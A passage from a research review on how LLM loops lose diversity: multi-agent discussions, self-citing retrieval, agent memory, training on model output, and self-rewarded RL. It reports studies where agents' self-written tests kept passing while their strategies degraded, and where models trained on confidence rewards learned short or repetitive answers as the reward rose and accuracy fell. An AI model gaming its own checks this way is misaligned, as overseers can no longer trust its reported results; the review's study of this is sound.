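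Groups of junior researchers scored 8.08 on the Vendi measure of diversity, compared with 4.65 for interdisciplinary groups of experts. On neuroscience, the experts kept recombining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses. The juniors proposed work on memory replay, attention and alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. A DeepSeek judge gave the experts' proposals a slightly higher overall score (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88) but rated the juniors' proposals as more workable.

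These scores pool proposals from all 20 topics, which overstates the difference for anyone who wants ideas on a single topic. Within a topic, the juniors averaged 2.76 and the experts 2.20, which cuts the juniors' lead from 74% to 25%. Part of the pooled gap probably arose because the experts brought the same themes to every topic, which made their proposals similar across topics.

Seniority alone doesn't explain the gap either. When Chen and colleagues put agents in groups with no leader and changed only their stated rank and the tone of their instructions, senior agents were slightly more varied than junior ones, with within-topic scores of 3.02 and 2.89.

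Leadership made a clearer difference. Groups with a leader who assigned directions scored 2.29 within a topic, compared with 3.09 for groups of equals. The gap persisted at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. In one session on reinforcement learning, the leader asked one agent to cover exploration and another to cover scalability. Neither proposed anything else, and the final title combined the two assignments. Agents opened turns with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and opened with disagreement in fewer than 1%.

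More than doubling the number of agents helped only a little. The average within-topic score rose 7%, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Chen and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47. This ratio is less useful than the 7% gain because every session produces one proposal however many agents take part, so the ratio would have fallen to 0.44 even if the extra agents had made no difference.

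Some of the study's results conflict with its explanation that contact between agents reduces variety. If that were the cause, agents that write down their ideas alone before talking should end up with more variety. They had more at the start of a session, but their final proposals scored 2.67 for variety within a topic, compared with 3.13 for groups whose members read everything from the beginning. The order was the same with GPT-5.1, although both arrangements did much better than the standard discussion for that model.

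The figures are also inconsistent. One comparison gives the plain groups of equals a within-topic score of 3.09, which would make them more varied than the junior groups. Another implies a score of about 1.66, which would make them the least varied of all. The size of the effect of structure is therefore less certain than the number of proposals suggests.

### Where the two studies conflict

The strongest evidence against the structural explanation is a run with only one agent. Kong and colleagues had a single model read its own earlier text for 200 rounds. Its output moved away from its opening and then levelled off, much as the groups' output did, so the plateau can occur without a leader, a partner or a discussion.

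Results for the distance between separate runs were less consistent. Runs with one Phi-4 agent were 0.28 closer together than runs with three, so adding agents made Phi-4's conversations more varied. With DeepSeek-V3, single-agent runs were about 0.22 further apart than three-agent runs, though chance could explain that result. Connecting agents evidently affects variety, but doesn't always reduce it.

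Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The headline distance of 0.192 describes movement within a conversation, while the scores of 8.08 and 4.65 describe a pool of finished work from separate sessions. Movement can increase while the pool becomes less diverse. If ten groups each pick a different subject and never leave it, every conversation stays close to its start, but the pool is very diverse. If all ten groups move through the same ten subjects, each conversation moves far from its start, but the pool contains little that a single group wouldn't have produced.

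Whether a study finds narrowing also depends on how long its conversations run. Chen and colleagues found that ideas within a session spread out over a few rounds while the group's general direction settled down. This and the narrowing in the other study can both be true, since a group could easily broaden its ideas for five rounds and then narrow them for the next 500. Conversations in the other study also moved away from their openings at first, and that study measured the fall in the number of topics by comparing the first 100 rounds with rounds 901 to 1,000.

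The findings conflict more directly on mixing different models. Kong and colleagues saw no benefit from mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in the same conversation. Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in junior groups and saw the within-topic score rise from 2.76 to 3.40. That gain is larger than the difference between junior and expert groups, which counts against the view that structure matters more than the models. In a smaller test on five topics, mixing raised the score of interdisciplinary groups by 34% but did not raise the score of junior groups.

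The task may explain this. Models that know different things can contribute different material to a proposal, but they have little reason to use that knowledge in a conversation with no set topic. The choice of models may also matter, but neither study tested enough combinations to show whether it does.

The results suggest that feeding a system its own output is enough to make it settle, and that how a group is organised affects how similar its separate sessions are. A designer who wants a wide range of ideas would therefore do better to run many short sessions without a leader than one long conversation.

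### Training that favours typical answers

Neither explanation accounts for how alike the agents were at the beginning. Developers make most chat models by training a base model to predict text, then using post-training to turn it into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Post-training may remove variety before any loop starts.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that, on open-ended questions, individual models repeat themselves and different models give strikingly similar answers. If so, a group of agents can look uniform without having influenced one another.

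*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) offers an explanation. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, so their ratings reward typical answers as well as good ones. Suppose a rating equals an answer's true quality plus α times the log-probability that the base model gives it. Post-training that maximises ratings, with a penalty β for moving away from the base model, then leads to

new p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

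This is the sharpening formula with an added quality term. Here the preference for likely text comes from human raters instead of the model's own judgement. If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels and only the sharpening is left.

For example, suppose a base model tells four equally funny jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, post-training changes these to about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If α is four times β, the first joke rises to 79% and the last falls below 0.1%.

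The same work suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask the model for several jokes instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, this method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level without further training. The model must therefore still be able to produce some of the lost variety, though it seldom does so in response to an ordinary request. The method wasn't among the thirteen interventions in the agent conversations, so nobody knows whether its benefit would last for hundreds of rounds.

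Kong and colleagues tried to test the role of post-training by running their conversations with Cydonia-24B and Noromaid-20B, two "uncensored" models that hobbyists had trained to refuse fewer requests. The conversations still narrowed with both models, and the researchers concluded that safety training isn't necessary for narrowing.

That doesn't rule out post-training in general as a cause. The hobbyists' training targeted refusals, and a model willing to discuss anything can still give the most typical answer. Their training was also added to an existing model, which doesn't return it to the base version. The study also compared the two models with a pool of unrelated ones. Relative to that pool, Cydonia's runs were 0.106 closer together and Noromaid's were 0.098 further apart, though Noromaid's difference was well within chance. Different architectures and training data could explain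 either result.

Base models can fall into loops too. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two of them, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*. Each model saw only the other's latest message and added at most 50 tokens. In 35 of 50 conversations, the pair began repeating itself within 25 turns. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of places the speaker liked to go, including the local pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank.

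So a conversation can get stuck without post-training. But this failure is cruder than that of the three agents that kept rewording the same ideas. The models had no instructions and almost no memory, and Maiti and colleagues didn't run the same conversations with assistant versions of them. Post-training could prevent literal repetition while making the ideas more uniform.

### Conversations that settle into a state of their own

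If the models themselves determine where a conversation goes, conversations should end up differently depending on which models take part. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping (2026), tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which a model argued with either a copy of itself or a different model. The researchers subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so the remainder reflected how a model talks more than what it was talking about.

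Debates between copies of the same model began in similar regions, then moved to different ones depending on the model. This happened when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and repeated runs of selected models returned to similar regions. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. Nemotron argued forcefully but agreed most of the time, while Grok kept rebutting its partner.

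Ko and Geiping also give each model a separation score, which compares its distance from the nearest other model with the spread of its own endpoints. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models' endpoints, so the score would be above 1 almost regardless of whether the models separate. Two equally scattered groups of endpoints with the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

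The long conversations with no topic provide independent support. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a passage. Over 1,000 rounds, it gave the correct model an average probability of 99% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The lowest figure was 72%, for GPT-4-mini, and guessing would give 20%. Each model's conversations had narrowed without all the models becoming alike.

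The best-known case of such a state is the "spiritual bliss" attractor described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. Ko and Geiping report that more than 90% of conversations followed this path. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth, so a small bias grew with every turn. That would fit a model whose starting tendencies are mild but all point the same way, though the cause is still poorly understood.

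In this example, the tendency toward warmth comes from the model, and the exchange amplifies it. A different partner might dampen that tendency or replace it with another.

Debates between different models support this. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the models' usual endpoints. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way toward its partners' endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

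As well as moving toward each other, the two models moved away from the line between their usual endpoints, by around 80% of the distance between those endpoints. A mixed pair can therefore reach a region that neither model would reach by talking to itself. That is a reason to keep testing mixed groups, although their conversations can settle just as firmly in the new region.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

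The most useful experiment would be to run the same loop on a base model and on the assistant built from it. If post-training causes the narrowing, the base model should keep more variety. If reading their own output is enough to cause it, both models should narrow, though perhaps toward different kinds of output. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at several stages of training, so researchers could also test at which stage the variety disappears.

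Base models don't reliably follow instructions, which makes a fair comparison harder. Researchers could give both versions the opening of a written dialogue to continue, instead of a chat prompt. They would also need to check that the text stays coherent, because a base model that drifts into nonsense could look very diverse.

Each version should then run under three conditions. In the first, the model answers the opening repeatedly without seeing its earlier output. In the second, it reads only its own history. In the third, several copies read one another's output. All three conditions should produce the same amount of text. A low score in the first condition would suggest that the model itself causes narrowing, and a further drop in the second would suggest that the loop adds to it. Only a difference between the second and third conditions would show the effect of connecting agents.

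Researchers should test the group's organisation in a similar way, adding or removing a leader while keeping the personas the same. For every condition, they should report both movement within a conversation and variety across a pool of equal size. At least six runs per condition would halve the average error found with three, giving researchers a fair chance of detecting a moderate improvement.

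## What happens when a loop stores its own output and reuses it

When a loop stores its output and reuses it, a mistake carries over into the next run instead of disappearing when the conversation ends. The store can be a set of searchable documents, an agent's notes, or the weights of a model trained on the output. Mistakes are easiest to undo in documents and hardest in weights. Someone who spots a false document can delete it, but a bad training example affects a huge number of weights, so the surest remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the model.

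### Documents that a model wrote and then cites

Many assistants search the web before answering and add the pages they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). People also publish articles written by language models, so a model may read its own earlier answer as if it were an independent source. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates what happens if this cycle repeats.

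The experiment began with a question, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and the pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited in answering it. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. It then expanded one of its answers into an article, which replaced one of the pages, and answered the question ten more times. In a more realistic version, the article was added to the original pages, and a search tool chose what the model read.

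Collapse here means that the answers have become the same, whether or not they are right. If a question asks for a list, the answers have collapsed when all ten name exactly the same things. For open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, GPT-5.2 compared ten sampled pairs of answers, and the answers counted as collapsed if it judged all ten pairs to be paraphrases. By this definition, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% had already collapsed in the first round, before the model had read any of its own writing. In control runs without self-written articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

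In the Twitch example, some streamers appeared in all ten of the first answers and others in only two. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in all the answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the first answers was now in every answer, and another who had appeared often was gone. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

Chance matters because each article records only one answer. A name that appears in half the answers has an even chance of being in the article, and the next ten answers then draw on that article. Common names usually stayed, but even those in all ten of the first answers disappeared about 7% to 10% of the time. The loop therefore drifts toward a fixed answer, which needn't be the one the model gave most often at first.

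Replacing one of the five to ten sources with a self-written article raised the share of list questions with collapsed answers from 3% to 22.8%. Replacing every source with self-written articles raised it only a little further, to 28.7%.

For list questions, the models cited their own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages by people. Their own articles were often better sources because they directly answered the exact question. But among sources to which GPT-5.2 gave top ratings for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own nearly three times as often as the originals.

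Druck and Smith suspect self-preference. Another possibility is that the article supports almost every point the model makes next, because it draws on an answer based on all the original pages. Druck and Smith's quality scores may not fully capture that advantage. Roytburg and colleagues' control for judges would also help distinguish these explanations. If a model cited another model's article just as often, the cause would be the kind of article, not who wrote it.

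The simulations also left out new pages written by people, which would slow the drift. Search companies may have safeguards, and Druck and Smith don't claim that the web has already collapsed in this way. Using their AI detector, they estimate that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 were AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. The first answers in the simulations came from a similar mix of pages and were still mostly varied. A group of agents that files its reports in a shared folder and searches that folder for later tasks may be at greater risk, because it has fewer outside pages to dilute its own.

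### Notes that lose their detail

An agent's memory is usually a text file or a database that it reads at the start of each task and updates at the end. One simple way to update it is to give a model the old notes and the latest experience and ask for new notes.

Rewriting stored notes can leave an agent less accurate than having no notes. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. A model rewrote the agent's whole memory after each task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

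That was a single case, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, the method that produced it, still scored 65.5% over the full set of ordinary tasks. But the risk is inherent in the design, because each rewrite can drop details that later rewrites can't restore. The same thing happened more gradually in the repeated translations.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding to the agent's memory instead of rewriting it. The memory is a list of short entries, each with a count of how often it helped or did harm. A model proposes new entries, and an ordinary program adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld, this raised the average score across all tasks from 42.4% without notes to 59.5%, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. The agent had no answer key, but it could see whether its code ran, so the loop was partly grounded.

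When the agent had no reliable feedback, the list could preserve mistakes along with useful lessons. On a task of labelling items in financial reports, accuracy fell from 70.7% without notes to 67.3% with them. On a financial calculation task, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered accuracy on both tasks. An itemised memory prevents the loss of detail, but it still needs a way to keep false entries out.

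### False records that reproduce

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what false records do after they enter an agent's store. (This group is separate from the two others in this report whose first author is a Chen.) Their agent answers a question after reading a few records drawn at random from the store, then adds its answer as a new record. It never deletes anything, so a false record can only become a smaller share of the total.

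In one set of 220 runs, nine-tenths of the records were false at the start. By the end, the stores were mostly false in 173 runs and mostly true in 39. Only 8 runs fell in between, so an average over all 220 would describe almost none of them.

In the martingale model of debate, an agent drew a ball of a given colour with probability equal to that colour's share of the urn, so the expected share never changed. A language model that reads several records can repeat the majority claim more often than its share of those records. Suppose 6 of 10 records are false. If the agent writes a false record 80% of the time, adding one record raises the expected false share from 60% to 61.8%, which makes the next record more likely to be false too. If it writes a false record only 40% of the time, perhaps because it can reliably recall the fact without the records, the expected share falls to 58.2% and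 false records start to become rarer.

The first few records matter most because each new one makes up a smaller part of a larger store. With 60 false records out of 100, the same 80% chance would raise the expected share of false records only to 60.2%. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that a fixed number of verified records helped more early than late for all five models they tested.

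A filter based on consistency raised the share of false records to about 99% for every model, because false records were already in the majority and new true ones conflicted with them. Labels showing where a record came from didn't help unless they also happened to indicate which records were true.

Even in a test of leading commercial models, most runs ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had predicted that fewer than half would. Prior knowledge gave some protection. When every record was false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

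The models could still produce the right answer when their stores were contaminated. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was right was about 38 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. False records had made the right answer unlikely on any one attempt, and clearing the store would probably restore much of the lost accuracy.

The exact rates depend heavily on how the agent retrieves its records. Replacing random selection with similarity search changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. Most real memory systems use some form of similarity search, so the division into clean and captured stores is more likely to apply to them than the percentages are.

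Agents may also store working procedures and tests for them. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) had agents develop both over many rounds. Weaker agents often found part of a useful strategy and then spoiled it in a later round, while the easy tests they had written still passed. Stronger agents were steadier, but their tests could still be poor predictors of how a strategy would perform under new conditions. If an agent stores a test that misses a fault, the fault can go undetected each time the agent reuses the test.

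### Why training on a model's own text loses the tail

Training can lose rare answers even if no judge rejects them. Druck and Smith explain this with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then loads it so that each face comes up as often as it did in those ten rolls. There is a 16% chance that the rolls include no 2. If so, the loaded die will never show a 2, and neither will any later die loaded to match its rolls.

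Now suppose a model gives a rare correct answer 1% of the time. Each new model trains on 100 samples from the last one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The first sample misses the rare answer with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

The chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and about 84% after ten. Larger samples make this answer less likely to disappear, but rarer answers are still at risk. With 10,000 samples per generation, an answer that starts at 0.01% has almost the same chance of disappearing.

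This differs from rewarding the majority answer, which pushes every other answer down in every run. Here the rare answer eventually takes over completely in about one chain in a hundred and is lost in the others, so its average probability across many independent chains stays at 1%.

Real models don't copy frequencies exactly. They can assign some probability to text that wasn't in the sample, which helps, but they also add errors of their own. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: the finite sample, limits on what a model can represent, and training that fails to find the best version of the model.

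*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of model collapse. In one example, after nine generations of training on model output, a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In the first stage of collapse, the models lost the rare cases in the original data, which is easy to miss because average performance can hold steady or seem to improve. In the second, they lost most of their variety and began to confuse unrelated ideas.

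### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the die example, each new die depends only on rolls of the last one. Developers training a model can instead keep the original data and add the new text to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models trained this way did not collapse.

Suppose the original 100 texts include one with the rare answer, and each generation adds 100 model-written texts to the collection instead of replacing it. Even if the next 1,000 texts all lack the rare answer, it makes up one in 1,100 of the training texts, so a later sample can include it again. If each generation discarded the old data, the answer couldn't return once it had disappeared.

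This doesn't make a closed loop safe, because the original texts came from outside it. Reusing them in each generation helps, much as keeping the original task in the prompt helps a self-refinement loop. The finding also applies only if someone has kept the original data.

By 2026 few researchers disputed that replacing all the data is much worse than adding to it. They still disagreed about how much protection adding provides, partly because they defined collapse differently. *Position* (2025) points out that the same results can count as collapse under one researcher's definition and not under another's. A model whose error rises and then levels off has collapsed if the term means any lasting harm, but not if it means unlimited decline.

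Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, make that difference precise for a simple statistical model that estimates the average and spread of bell-shaped data. Each round adds a batch that mixes new real data with samples from the current estimate, without labels to tell them apart. If the batches contain no new real data, the estimate doesn't converge on the truth, but the expected squared error in the average never exceeds twice what it was with the original sample.

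The estimate converges on the truth if enough new real data keeps arriving. For each round, Turgeman and Tirer multiply the share of the batch that is real by the batch's share of the whole collection, then add up these products over all rounds. The estimate converges exactly when that sum grows without limit.

If the batches are of equal size, the batch in round t makes up roughly 1/t of the collection. With 1% real data in every batch, the sum is therefore about

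0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which has no limit, so even 1% is enough. If the real share itself shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the terms become 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum is finite, and the estimate never settles on the truth.

Convergence can be very slow, however. If model-written data makes up less than half of each batch, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. If it makes up 90%, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much. Filtering out model-written text could therefore be worthwhile even where collapse isn't a danger. An experiment with a small image generator gave results consistent with the theory, but the proof doesn't cover language models.

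Other results are less reassuring. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, but it also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions and collapse very quickly even when data is added. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. It also reports the criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeats a warning that collapse may affect languages and communities with little data earlier and more severely, because much of the data about them is in the tail of the distribution.

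Given this evidence, a model is unlikely to collapse suddenly if its developers keep their old data and continue to collect new data. Rare material could still disappear gradually, which would be harder to notice.

### Training on a model's own approval

Developers usually reward some of a model's outputs over others instead of training on everything it writes. If the reward comes from the model itself, the loop is closed. The formula for majority rewards given earlier comes from He and colleagues, who also ran this kind of training at length, mostly with a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems.

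At first, rewarding the most common answer worked as well as using an answer key, or slightly better, on three sets of contest problems. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The same thing happened with four other rewards based on the model's confidence. Careful tuning delayed the decline, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole response, which taught the model to give short answers because each added token lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.003%. Two other rewards averaged confidence over the tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Rewarding the majority answer worked for longer than these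 three, as did rewarding the model for predictions that were far from uniform.

The formula for majority rewards explains why accuracy rises better than it explains why accuracy later falls. If training only strengthened the leading answer to each question, accuracy would rise until the model always gave that answer, then level off. Accuracy can collapse only if training on some questions also worsens the answers to others. A model can agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer to every question, and *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models learned to do that.

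The effect of training-set size fits this account. He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did. With 32 problems, the model's probabilities also moved only about half as far from their original values as with 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorised answers to the small set without changing its general behaviour.

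They even chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet the model improved on other contest problems. It may have learned something general, such as how to format an answer. Training on a small set is therefore safer for the model's other abilities, but the model can still learn wrong answers to the questions in the set.

Another exception was a number game in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. When He and colleagues had the model check its own solutions and used its verdicts as the reward, accuracy kept improving. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the right combination, so this supports the view that a loop can improve where there is a generation-verification gap. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but later recovered. The base model, which had no instruction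 training, succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tested, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. This kind of loop can therefore depend on the prompt's wording if the model follows instructions poorly.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examined which reward errors cause the harm. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time, a second 30% and a third 10%, and a majority vote rewards only the most common answer. If the first answer is right, the vote scores every response correctly. If the second is right, the vote wrongly rewards 60% of the responses and wrongly denies a reward to 30%. The vote therefore rewards more wrong responses when the model is more confident in a wrong answer.

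Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by corrupting correct rewards on arithmetic problems in controlled ways. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. A false reward pushes the model toward a mistake, while a missing one only weakens the push toward the right answer.

Several models then pooled their answers to set the reward, with less weight given to answers on which they disagreed. This beat the best single-model method by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with an answer key. The method used no outside check, so better design can considerably improve a closed loop. But the pool can still reward a mistake that all the models share.

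Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so they can undo a collapse by restoring a copy from before it began. To find out when it began, they need at least a few questions with known answers, because the model's own reward keeps rising during the collapse.

### Collapse when the reward comes from outside

This kind of failure can happen even with an outside check. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems and rewarded it only when a grading program accepted its code. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was one run, but shorter runs with several random seeds and with a smaller model showed the same rise and fall.

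The grader was independent of the model, so the loop was grounded. Lin argues that the training first strengthened useful habits, then fixed on narrow patterns that had earned rewards and overwrote the model's broader skill at writing code. Penalties for moving away from the original model didn't prevent this. Stopping each stage soon after the expected peak and carrying the best copy forward raised the final score from 11.8% to 22.2%. A different training method, GRPO, scored 20.7%, though its accuracy still dropped about 17 points from the peak within each stage.

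Some of the collapse in He and colleagues' runs could therefore come from the training method as well as the reward. But the reward seems to have mattered a great deal, because training the same model on the same problems with an answer key didn't lead to the same decline.

Reasoning can also deteriorate without the usual warning signs. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, web shopping and maths, using rewards from the tasks themselves. During such training, developers often monitor a model's entropy, a measure of how much its responses to the same prompt vary. The agents' responses stayed varied, but their reasoning became so generic that it would have suited one puzzle as well as another. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse.

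They separate two kinds of variety, using X for the prompt and Z for the reasoning:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z|X) is the variety among responses to a single prompt, and I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about its prompt.

Suppose the model alternates between two lines of reasoning for each of four puzzles. If all eight lines are different, H(Z|X) is 1 bit and I(X;Z) is 2 bits. If the model uses the same two lines for every puzzle, H(Z|X) is still 1 bit, but I(X;Z) is zero. A developer who measured only the variety within each puzzle would see no change.

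To estimate mutual information during training, Wang and colleagues tested whether the model's own probabilities could be used to match a piece of reasoning to the right prompt. This matching got worse before the agents' performance did. Across training runs, the best version of the measure correlated with task success at 0.39, while the entropy measures had weak negative correlations. The measure is therefore useful as an early warning, but it only partly predicts success.

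They attribute this to prompts that teach the model very little. If every attempt at a puzzle fails, or every attempt succeeds, the rewards don't favor any attempt over another. The update then comes mostly from the other parts of the training objective, which keep the model varied and close to its original version. These parts apply to every prompt alike, and they gradually reduce the differences between the model's responses to different prompts.

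Dropping the prompts whose rewards varied least raised Qwen2.5-3B's average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, and its success on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%. The rewards were accurate throughout, so a correct outside signal can still give the model too little to learn from.

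## How much checking from outside the loop is enough

A loop can decline even with an accurate outside check, as Lin's coding model did when a grading program scored its work. Other loops do well with a check that covers only part of their work. How much checking is enough therefore depends on what the check can detect, where it sits in the loop, and how often it runs.

### Which signals are most reliable

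In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a loop can use to tell good work from bad, starting with the most reliable:

| Signal | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Claims that someone has written in a formal language | Few tasks fit this form |
| Running the program, with tests | Code and anything else a computer can execute | Misses faults that no test looks for |
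| Learned judge | Almost any text | Makes mistakes that a generator can learn to exploit |
| The model's own confidence | Anything the model writes | Tends to share the errors in the answer |

The less reliable signals cover more tasks. A proof checker can't assess an essay, but a model can give a confidence score for anything. Of the four signals, only proof checkers and program runs make a loop grounded.

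Chen and colleagues observe that systems with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement. They call this "a qualitative pattern" rather than a measured law, because nobody has tested each signal in the same loop.

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures on where such loops exist. (This is not the Tan group that studied self-confirming rewards.) Of 45 self-improving systems, 69% improved against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The paper separately counts 55 loops in 22 fields and grades each field by how people check practical work in it. From easiest to hardest, the grades run from executable tests, through simulation, reproduction of a published result and laboratory measurement, to an expert's opinion where no correct answer exists. Of the 55 loops, 53 were in fields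 with one of the three easiest kinds of check.

The link between ease of checking and the number of loops does not seem to arise only because models are better at subjects that are easy to check. The link remained after Tan, Sun and colleagues adjusted for models' scores on knowledge tests, with a correlation of −0.67. When they instead adjusted for ease of checking, the remaining link between knowledge and loops could have been due to chance. Models scored between 68% and 81% on knowledge tests in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, yet these five fields had only one loop among them, a narrow one in law.

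This count of loops doesn't measure how much any of them improved, though. Researchers prefer problems on which experiments are quick and cheap, so the same pattern could appear even if a loop with an expert reviewer improved just as much per review.

### One check in ten rounds

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, tested the effect of a single outside check. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each revised their own output for ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Half of the 144 sequences had no outside help. In the other half, the model received one check at round three, such as a calculation or the result of running code, and then went back to revising alone.

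DeVilling mainly measured edit distance, roughly the share of the text that differs between one draft and the next. Without a check, edit distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell by 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with a check, it rose by 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four, and the drafts kept changing afterwards.

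But the amount of change between drafts doesn't measure improvement. A loop that has found the right answer should stop changing it, while a loop that keeps switching a date between 1912 and 1921 changes its draft every round without improving it. Edit distance, like embedding distance, also barely changes when a loop corrects a single wrong digit.

On the arithmetic and code tasks, accuracy in the unchecked sequences stayed level or fell slightly, so finding the right answers was not why the drafts settled. DeVilling reports no accuracy for the sequences with a check. The study shows that a check made the models rewrite more, but not that the rewritten answers were better. Chen and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing the difference between a loop that improves and one that makes no progress.

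Any new text in the prompt might have had the same effect. Kong and colleagues' agents also changed course briefly when they received unrelated text. An irrelevant or false "check" at round three would have been a useful control. The instructions may also have contributed to the decline, because they told the models to improve their answers without adding new information.

In the forum post *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling answers the objection that the models were merely settling on a standard wording by arguing that accuracy should then have risen as they approached the right form. That doesn't follow, since a model can settle on a standard wording for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. DeVilling does accept that models can correct themselves when they have access to outside evidence.

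### Checking the problems or checking the answers

A designer who can make only a limited number of checks has to choose what to check. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in self-play, where a model writes its own problems, solves them and trains on the results. In one role, the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs, and in the other it predicted what those programs would print.

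The Python interpreter could serve as an outside check in two places. As a data filter, it ran each new program twice, and only programs that worked and printed the same output both times entered the training set. As a source of rewards, it showed whether the solver's prediction was right. The alternative was a closed reward, which the solver received when its 16 attempts at a problem agreed with one another.

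Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program returns one whole number. Before training, the model was correct about 14% of the time in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Data filter | Reward for the solver | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60% to 63% |
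| Off | Correct answers | 0.2% to 0.6% | 50% to 58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2% to 0.7% | 18% to 38% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. The filter showed only that a problem had a definite answer, not what a program printed, so it gave the solver much less outside information than an answer key provides.

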